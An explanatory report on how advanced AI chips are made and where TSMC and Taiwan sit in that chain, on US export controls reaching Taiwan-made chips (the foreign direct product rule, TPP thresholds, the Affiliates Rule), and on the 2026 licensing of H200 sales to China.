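# US chip export controls on China and the control of Taiwan's chip factories: who gets advanced AI chips

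## How an AI chip is made and which steps depend on Taiwan

An AI chip is a processor built to do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run artificial-intelligence models. People in the industry loosely call all of them GPUs (graphics processing units) because the first ones were developed from video-game hardware. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of those designs, and most of its factories are in Taiwan.

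Since October 2022, the US government has limited which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. The limits cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan as well as goods shipped from the United States. They would work very differently if Beijing controlled TSMC's factories, so both the export rules and the future of those factories affect who gets advanced AI chips and who makes that decision.

Taiwan governs itself, with an elected president and parliament, its own army and its own currency. Its formal name is the Republic of China. The People's Republic of China has never ruled the island but claims it as Chinese territory and reserves the right to use force to achieve unification. The United States recognised Beijing in 1979 and ended official relations with Taipei. It acknowledges but does not endorse Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, sells Taiwan arms, and deals with its government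 through a nominally private institute. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese state media reported that President Xi Jinping had warned of conflict if "the Taiwan question" were mishandled, according to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published by the think tank Council on Foreign Relations.

### From a design in California to a wafer in Taiwan

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs chips but owns no chip factory. Each design is a set of files that fix the position of every transistor and wire. Nvidia says its current data-centre chip, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors, spread over two pieces of silicon (dies) that work as one processor. That is about 62 percent more than the previous generation, Blackwell, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*.

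The alternatives to Nvidia's chips mostly depend on the same factories that Nvidia uses. AMD sells a competing system, Google designs its own chips, and OpenAI has designed one with the American firm Broadcom. OpenAI chose TSMC to make its chip, and AMD's system depends on several Taiwanese suppliers, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. This arrangement became common because a modern chip factory, or fab, costs tens of billions of dollars and recovers that cost only if it runs near full capacity, which few designers could manage with their own orders. TSMC also provides masks (the master patterns for each layer of a chip), packaging and support for designers, according to its annual report.

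Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, wash away the exposed parts, and etch or fill what lies underneath. They repeat this for dozens of layers over months. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a die and the less energy each one uses. The industry calls each generation of this technology a process node and names it in nanometres: 7, 5, 3 and now 2. These names stopped matching any physical length on the chip long ago and are best read as version numbers. Rubin uses N3P, a refined form of TSMC's 3-nanometre node, which is one generation behind the newest. The 2-nanometre node went into mass production in the last quarter of 2025, and TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five fabs are starting to ramp it up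 this year.

Fabs print the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography because ordinary ultraviolet light is too coarse. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the beam with mirrors. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells these machines. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, known as the reticle limit, and a single die normally can't be bigger than that. Rubin has two dies because each is already about as large as the limit allows.

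Intel and Samsung come close to being able to make Rubin. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, whose first was not due until the third. But those devices were a laptop processor and a phone processor, both much smaller than a Rubin die, and a large die is harder to make because a single flaw can ruin more silicon. Each foundry also has its own design rules, so a customer that switches needs a new version of the chip, then test chips, then a reserved production line. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) in July, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the whole process takes about five years. Wei has every reason to make switching sound hard, but the biggest chip designers have had good reason to want a second supplier for years,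 and they keep coming back to TSMC. The nearer substitute for TSMC's factories in Taiwan is the fabs it is building in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

### Memory, packaging and assembly

A processor this fast sits idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the delay. Its makers stack memory chips and connect them with vertical wires, and the stack sits right beside the processor. Each Rubin carries 288 gigabytes of the latest type, HBM4, according to HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA's Vera Rubin AI Superchip*. A good laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

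For HBM, South Korea matters more than Taiwan. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. With three main suppliers in two countries, HBM production is less concentrated than that of EUV machines, but still concentrated enough to be a risk. All three companies can currently charge high prices. In July, Wei joked to analysts that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin; TSMC's own was 67.7 percent.

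The next step, joining the memory to the processor, takes place in Taiwan. This is called advanced packaging, and it combines several dies and memory stacks into one unit. Older packaging just put a finished chip into a protective case with metal contacts. TSMC's main version of advanced packaging for AI chips is CoWoS, "chip on wafer on substrate". The dies and memory sit side by side on a thin layer of extremely fine wiring, which is mounted on a larger base, the substrate, that connects the assembly to the circuit board. Without this step, a Rubin die and a stack of Korean memory can't exchange data fast enough to be of use.

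The main difficulty in packaging is size. In October Wei said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit, and doubted that anyone else could (张, *台积电法说会*, in Chinese). Five reticles cover about 43 square centimetres, a little less than a credit card. Versions of nine and fourteen reticles are in development. The difficulty already seems to affect what Nvidia can sell. Its next chip, Rubin Ultra, was rumoured to join four dies in one package, but TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that foundry planning is still based on two.

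TSMC shares packaging and testing with specialist companies known as OSATs (outsourced assembly and test). The most important ones here are also Taiwanese, so using them moves little of the work off the island. NVIDIA's list of main partners in Taiwan includes SPIL, which packages chips, KYEC, which tests them, and Kinsus and Unimicron, which make substrates. The most likely substitute from outside Taiwan is Intel's packaging technology, EMIB-T. When an analyst raised it in July as a competitive threat, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed it. He said packaging was in such short supply that it was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers. Any chip that Intel packages must also still be made on a wafer, quite possibly by TSMC.

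TSMC describes its packaging capacity in financial terms and does not give a wafer count. Packaging brought in slightly more than 10 percent of revenue in 2025, and management expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together receive between 10 and 20 percent of this year's capital budget, or about $6 billion to $13 billion. These figures show that the packaging business is growing fast from a small base, but they can't be converted into a number of AI chips.

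The last step is assembly. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly as part of a rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet with 72 of the chips, their companion processors, cooling and network equipment. On May 31, 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that the racks were going into full production, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries taking part and 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone. By July the first ones were running at Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies, as NVIDIA reported. Many of the big assemblers are Taiwanese: Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec, Pegatron. But they have plants abroad, and Dell, HPE and Supermicro of the United States build servers as well. Of all the steps this is the easiest to move, at least on paper. NVIDIA also states that more than a million rack components come together in Taiwan from 25 factory sites, so moving it would take a while. (Nvidia published these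 counts around a trade event in Taipei, where a company has no reason to play down its local ties.)

### Counting chips of different strength

A count of chips means little when one model does several times the work of another. Researchers therefore convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, after a chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022. The research group Epoch AI explains its method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, divide it by the same figure for the H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

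H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations of the chip ÷ peak operations of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses 16-bit figures for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. AI compute, the total computing power of the AI chips that someone owns or can use, is also measured in H100-equivalents.

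The unit is handy but a bit crude, because it measures only peak arithmetic. It overstates the performance of chips with slow memory or a poor network connection, which matters when comparing American chips with Chinese ones. Chip companies also book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so a chip can appear in the sales data weeks or months before it is running in a data centre.

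### Three shares that people often confuse

Statements about Taiwan's share of "the chip market" can refer to quite different things.

Headlines about TSMC's market share nearly always refer to foundry revenue, the money that companies earn by making chips to order. TSMC's share of the market for all chips, including memory, sensors, car electronics and the processors that Intel makes for itself, is far smaller. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5.4 percent, according to the same ranking in Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market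 Share* put TSMC at 73 percent and Samsung at 7 percent in the first quarter, so TrendForce and Counterpoint evidently define the market a little differently.

These numbers measure revenue rather than wafers produced, and TSMC charges more per wafer than any other foundry. *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*, from Tom's Hardware, lists three reasons for TSMC's lead: rising wafer prices, its volume at the newest nodes and its packaging. TSMC's share also differs from Taiwan's, because TSMC has some fabs abroad and a second Taiwanese foundry, UMC, holds another 4 percent.

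Advanced logic is a narrower category that covers processors made at 7 nanometres or below and excludes memory. TSMC publishes the share of its wafer revenue that comes from each node. The third-quarter figures are from 郑 (2026), *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, an article on the October results.

| Process node | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue, Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 30% | 33% |
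| 5 nm | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 77% | 79% |

The bottom row shows the share of TSMC's sales that comes from advanced chips, not TSMC's share of the world's advanced chips. The foundry rankings don't split the market by node, but they can be used to estimate a minimum for that second share. TSMC's revenue in the second quarter was $40.2 billion. Roughly 15 percent of that came from packaging and other services, and advanced wafers made up 77 percent of the rest, or about $26 billion. Based on TrendForce's market shares, Samsung's foundry and SMIC together had revenue of a little over $6 billion from all their nodes. Even if all of it had come from advanced chips, TSMC would still have had about 80 percent of the contract market for advanced logic. The true figure must be a good deal higher, since both rivals sell plenty of older chips. This estimate excludes Intel's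 own processors.

Nearly all advanced AI chips outside China come from TSMC, most of them from Taiwan. It is hard to be more precise because the evidence is mostly a list of TSMC's customers rather than percentages. Nvidia, AMD, Google and now OpenAI all have TSMC make their main AI chips, and Wei said in October that almost every AI company works with it. The clearest exception is Chinese chips made by Chinese foundries. AI chips' share can't be read from TSMC's sales, because its "high-performance computing" category, which reached 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter, also includes ordinary processors for PCs and servers.

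### The shortage of 2026

Throughout 2026 customers wanted more of these chips than TSMC could make. In January its management told analysts that the supply of TSMC's wafers, not electricity, was the main constraint on AI. At the shareholders' meeting in June, Wei called the year's growth in demand "insane" and said there were "restrictions" throughout the supply chain, from memory and testing to cooling and power supplies. He also said that the machines that make advanced chips were in short supply, which the equipment makers blamed on missing components (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Six weeks later TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans because it books equipment well in advance. Both statements can be true if TSMC has ordered enough machines for its planned expansion but that expansion is too small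 to meet demand.

TSMC has responded by raising its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, adding 3-nanometre fabs in three countries, and planning 13 new fabs for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years. Meanwhile, it is rationing its output, and Wei said TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers and balance the different kinds of processor. When the lines are full, giving more wafers to one buyer leaves fewer for others, and this applies to chips for China too.

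The shortage may be smaller than the orders suggest, because customers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Wei told the analysts that every customer tells the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC therefore checks on the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure that the chips won't end up in storage. In October Wei still called the gap between supply and demand large, and he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, as customers were raising their forecasts while TSMC built more fabs. After AI shares fell sharply, the Taiwanese premier invited business leaders on November 23 to a meeting meant to steady confidence. A senior TSMC executive, Hou Yung-ching, said there that the industry's growth had not changed, and according to the headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026), advanced capacity still falls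 short of demand. An executive at such a meeting was very unlikely to say anything else. TSMC's spending is better evidence, because the company loses a great deal of money if it builds fabs that nobody needs.

New fabs won't add capacity soon. The extra 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, that TSMC announced in October should start volume production in the first half of 2028.

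## How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A Taiwanese company that builds a server around Nvidia's Blackwell chips needs a US government licence to sell it to the Singapore office of a company based in Beijing. This applies even if TSMC made the processors in Taiwan, the memory came from South Korea, and no part of the server has ever been in the United States.

The US government's authority to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of August 2018. Section 1753 lets the government regulate exports, shipments from one foreign country to another (reexports) and transfers within a foreign country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The act covers only items under US jurisdiction,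 and BIS specifies which items those are in the Export Administration Regulations.

### Jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip

The regulations cover goods inside the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods with more than a set share of American parts. A chip made in Taiwan may contain no American parts. For such goods, BIS uses the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a product was made.

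A direct product is whatever comes immediately out of using a technology or a piece of software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules* (2024), a summary table, lists twelve versions of the rule, for targets as different as satellites, Iran and the Russian army. The version for AI chips offers two ways to bring a chip under US law, according to the text in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*:

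- The chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself under US rules, such as an American company's design data or chip-design programs.
- The chip comes from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed US technology, or from a plant with a "major component" of that kind. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, and it counts even if someone built it outside the United States.

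Either condition is enough if the chip is also powerful enough to be on the control list. The second is very broad, because one essential machine based on American technology brings every listed chip from that factory under US law, whoever designed it.

The rule originally applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to certain countries, or to a company headquartered in one of them. Its scope is now worldwide, and BIS kept it that way in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether a chip under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who is buying it. For example, a Blackwell chip going from Taiwan to a German company's data centre in Frankfurt is under US jurisdiction but needs no licence.

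### The item, the destination and the buyer

The Commerce Control List gives each kind of controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain even one of them have the code 4A090. One company complained that this was too broad for civilian products, but BIS refused to change it because buyers could otherwise get the chips by ordering them inside other products (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

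BIS sorts destination countries into groups. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. Macau is outside the group, but the chip rules name it separately. Licence requirements also cover most countries in two wider groups, D:1 and D:4. Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. The rule exempts American-headquartered buyers in those five countries if the seller files reports.

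The server bound for Singapore therefore needs a licence because of its destination. It would have needed one in 2024 as well, because of the buyer. Since November 17, 2023 a licence requirement has followed any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever in the world the company takes delivery. Without this, a Chinese cloud company could have opened a subsidiary in a friendly country and bought the same chips there. The 2023 rule also set the policy for applications: BIS presumes that it will refuse those for D:5 countries and for companies based in them, and presumes that it will approve most others. (A January 2026 rule softened the first presumption for chips of about the H200's strength.)

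Some buyers face further restrictions because they are on BIS's Entity List, which names companies and institutions that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Footnotes on the list apply special versions of the foreign direct product rule to some of them. BIS created the first of these for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company. In 2022 it did the same for Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. The footnotes for Huawei and the computing organisations cover any item that American technology or equipment helped to make, regardless of how powerful the chip is, and Huawei's explicitly includes unfinished wafers. A modest phone processor for Huawei can therefore need a licence when a far stronger chip for a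 German company doesn't.

### Why TSMC obeys

TSMC can't easily avoid American equipment. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Even ASML's Dutch EUV machines use a light source developed in San Diego. Chip designers mostly use software from two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. A factory also needs spare parts, software updates and visiting engineers from its suppliers long after it has bought the machines.

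BIS can put pressure on a foreign company without sending anyone to Taiwan, because it can add the company to the Entity List and cut it off from American suppliers. In its November 2026 rule, BIS mentions this penalty and temporary export bans for foreigners who help evade the controls. It also threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

TSMC's dependence on US customers matters at least as much. Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI must obey US export law, and TSMC could hardly replace their orders with Chinese ones. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers when BIS extended the direct product rule to Huawei's chip designs in May 2020, but TSMC immediately stopped taking its orders and stopped deliveries that September.

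Nagpal argues in *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)* that such controls work only as long as American technology dominates the supply chain. That seems right for the law as well as the threat. The second part of the rule would not cover a factory with no essential equipment based on American technology, and the first part would not cover a Chinese design made there with Chinese software.

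### How the rules measure a chip

The control list needs a number to separate an AI chip from an ordinary one. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these is a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of AI arithmetic, and the formula multiplies by 2 to count both. Chip companies' data sheets already count both, so in practice you multiply the advertised rate by the bit length. BIS ignores the doubled rate that many data sheets also print for "sparse" data, in which many values are zero. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest applies.

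Multiplying by the bit length stops a company from changing a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by quoting its speed for a different kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 296 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 2,368 either way.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get round with a larger number of small, efficient chips. The two measures together define two classes of controlled chip, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, lay out:

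| Class | A chip belongs to it if |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is at least 4,800; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP is from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP is at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

Here is the calculation for four chips, using the peak dense rates that Nvidia and AMD publish. The B300 is the strongest version of Blackwell.

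| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 4.4 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 14,000 | 4 | about 56,000 | 11.7 |

Three of the four chips are far above the TPP threshold, so their performance density doesn't matter. The results also fit those of Del Sozzo and colleagues, who report that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. They use these ratios to measure the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best one Nvidia may sell to China. By that measure, allowing H200 sales closed most of the gap.

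Density does matter for the H20. Its TPP is 2,368 and its die has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. The chip falls outside the first test for 3A090.b because its TPP is below 2,400, and outside the second because its density is below 3.2. A chip with that TPP needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres to stay below 3.2. Nvidia met the limit by using the H100's die with most of its arithmetic power removed. Each H20 therefore takes up as much of a TSMC wafer as an H100 does, even though wafers are scarce.

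### Each new line and the chips built to fit it

BIS announced the first controls on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS seems to have chosen these thresholds to cover Nvidia's A100, which scores 4,992 and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by designing chips that met just one. It released the A800 and H800, close copies of the A100 and H100 with slower links. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold, and Nvidia sold it to China legally for much of 2023. Slower links hinder training, in which thousands of chips work on one model, but programmers can partly compensate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did so with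 a few thousand H800s, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and adding the density test. It also replaced the old measure with TPP, after companies complained that nobody had defined an "operation". The same rule, which took effect on November 17, introduced the headquarters test and extended the controls to countries through which chips might reach China.

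Nvidia responded with three new chips for China, almost certainly designed to fall just within the limits. The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 line. The L20's TPP of about 1,912 is high enough for the density test to apply, but its density is 3.14, under the limit of 3.2. The L2 is too dense to pass that test, but its TPP of about 1,544 is below 1,600, where the test begins. None of this broke the law, and a government that publishes an exact limit should expect companies to design products that come just within it.

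The 2023 formula also left out memory speed. The H20 reads its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a finished model, so the H20 was more useful than you would expect from its TPP. The US government evidently agreed, since in April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

The next large package, issued on December 2, 2024, mostly covered what China needs to make AI chips itself. BIS added two foreign direct product rules and new controls on high-bandwidth memory to delay China's development of advanced AI and of its own chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. It also added 140 names to the Entity List. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports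 eight new entries on the control list. The memory control matters because the main suppliers are Korean, and the direct product rule reaches their factories much as it reaches TSMC's. The control covers memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which in practice leaves the older HBM2 available to China and restricts nearly everything newer. Memory already packaged with a processor is exempt because BIS judges the finished chip by its TPP and density instead.

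### The AI Diffusion Rule and its long afterlife

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried a much broader approach with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for the most powerful AI chips everywhere in the world, with easier terms for some countries. The rule also placed the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. A day later BIS published a separate rule on foundries, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires them to presume that an advanced chip for an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip.

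Companies and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The Biden administration had moved the headquarters test for the strongest chips into the new worldwide requirement and left the test for the weaker 3A090.b chips where it was. As an apparently unplanned result, an exporter could read the May 2025 announcement to mean that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, now needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones.

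BIS rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026). It argued that the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule had never covered the test. The administration surely wanted this policy all along, because the other reading makes no sense, but the guidance came a year late for exporters. BIS did at least tell genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice".

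The move also made the test stricter. Previously, it applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the buyer was Chinese-owned. That condition is now gone, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. A seller who honestly didn't know that the buyer had a parent company in Shenzhen can still be liable.

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, in the same rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, though BIS normally writes its own rules. The text uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order changed the term. BIS is taking comments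 until January 19, 2027, so details may still change.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a listed company can get around it by setting up a new one. BIS tried to fix this long-standing weakness on September 30, 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends a listing to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so if one listed company owns 30 percent of a supplier and another owns 25 percent, the supplier counts as listed.

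The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, during a trade truce with China. Under the Federal Register notice, the rule would return automatically when the suspension ended, but on November 9, 2026, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

On the same day, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American companies and organisations, also for two months, and its commerce ministry linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). BIS's notice doesn't mention a bargain, but the timing strongly suggests one. If so, the Affiliates Rule is now partly leverage, and its future depends more on the talks than on whether it would work.

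Suspending the Affiliates Rule has a limited effect on finished AI chips because the headquarters test already covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, whether or not they are on the Entity List. The rule would matter more for goods outside the advanced-chip list, such as ordinary manufacturing equipment and parts, which an unlisted subsidiary can often still buy.

### Is this overreach?

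Foreign governments have objected to American rules of this kind for decades. International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. A Taiwanese company's sale to a Chinese company from a factory in Taiwan fits neither category. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community said this violated international law, and Reagan dropped the measure within months.

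The strength of the objection depends on the chip. Nvidia is an American company, and few lawyers would deny that the United States may tell it whom to supply. The question is harder when a Chinese company designs the chip and TSMC makes it, because the only American connection may be a machine that TSMC bought years ago.

The American reply is that anyone who buys controlled technology from the United States accepts US export law with it and is free to buy elsewhere. Congress also included reexports and transfers within foreign countries in the 2018 act, so BIS is not stretching its powers under domestic law. The United States also cites national security. When a commenter argued that the controls contradicted American support for free trade, BIS answered that they were "not implemented as protective trade measures" and pointed to China's use of advanced computers to design nuclear and hypersonic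 weapons.

The argument about consent is weakened because BIS applied the new terms in 2022 to machines already in Taiwanese factories, and because several kinds of equipment could not be bought elsewhere. The security argument is stronger, but it has no obvious limit, since a government can describe almost any advanced technology as useful to an army.

Other governments' conduct has weakened the objection more than these arguments have. Taiwan, whose territory is at issue, put Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC on its own export-control list in June 2025, and so has been helping to enforce much the same policy. China issued rules in 2021 to counter what it called the unjustified extraterritorial use of foreign laws. But in October 2025 it claimed control over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent by value of certain Chinese rare earths, before suspending the measure a month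 later. Beijing can now hardly argue that controlling foreign-made goods in this way is unlawful in itself.

An American court is unlikely to rule on BIS's export rules, because the 2018 act exempts them from the usual requirement of public comment and from most ordinary judicial review. The more serious limit on the rules is commercial. Commenters told BIS in 2023 that controls without allies would alienate trading partners and that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS conceded that Chinese suppliers might get an opening, but replied that it had aimed at "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make itself. That answer holds only until another supplier makes those items. Each time a factory replaces an American machine with a foreign one, BIS also loses one of its grounds for claiming jurisdiction over the factory's chips.

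## Licensed sales of American AI chips to China

A Chinese company can legally get a controlled Nvidia chip for its own data centre in China only if Nvidia obtains a US licence and the Chinese government then lets the chip in. The US licensing rule took effect on January 15, 2026, and the best Nvidia chip that qualifies under it is the H200, which first shipped in 2024. So far, the Chinese government has been harder to persuade than the US government.

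### Chips and rare earths

The chip licences grew out of a trade dispute. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. China refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in very strong magnets. That same April, it began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for the magnets, and within weeks some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop work. When the H20 ban ended in July, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said openly that this was part of a deal over magnets. Until then, American officials had mostly described chip controls as a security matter that was not open to negotiation.

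The H20 deal brought in very little money. Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. But Chinese regulators asked whether the chip had a hidden tracking or shutdown function, which Nvidia denied, and they discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began.

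That autumn, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, and ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth controls, with special scrutiny of exports used to make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed to suspend both measures for a year. China's licence requirement from April stayed in force, so Beijing could still slow the supply of magnets.

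On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes this as a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, and adds that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for it for months. The White House's published terms of the Busan truce did not mention the H200, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was a concession to Xi and how much a favour to Nvidia.

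### The conditions for a licence

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law. It replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, in which BIS and other agencies consider each application and may still refuse it. The presumption of refusal still applies to applicants that don't provide or promise the required certification.

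A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The memory limit fills a gap in the 2023 formula. The H200 qualifies easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at 20,920 and 6,000, and BIS names both chips as examples, so it probably set the limits to include the MI325X. Nvidia's B300 far exceeds both limits.

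The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This requirement is meant to keep companies from designing chips for China to fit within the export limits, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20.

Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule describes this as a share of the product shipped, while the regulation adds up TPP, but the result is the same for a single chip model. The count runs from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped two million H200s to American customers since 2024, it could send one million to China, which would then have a third of the combined total. A chip that Nvidia has never sold in the United States would have a limit of zero. According to Liu, in *Nvidia Plots China Comeback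 With New AI Chip*, Nvidia planned to start shipping a new chip for Chinese customers in small batches by the end of 2026. Because of that limit, the new chip would presumably have to be weak enough to need no licence.

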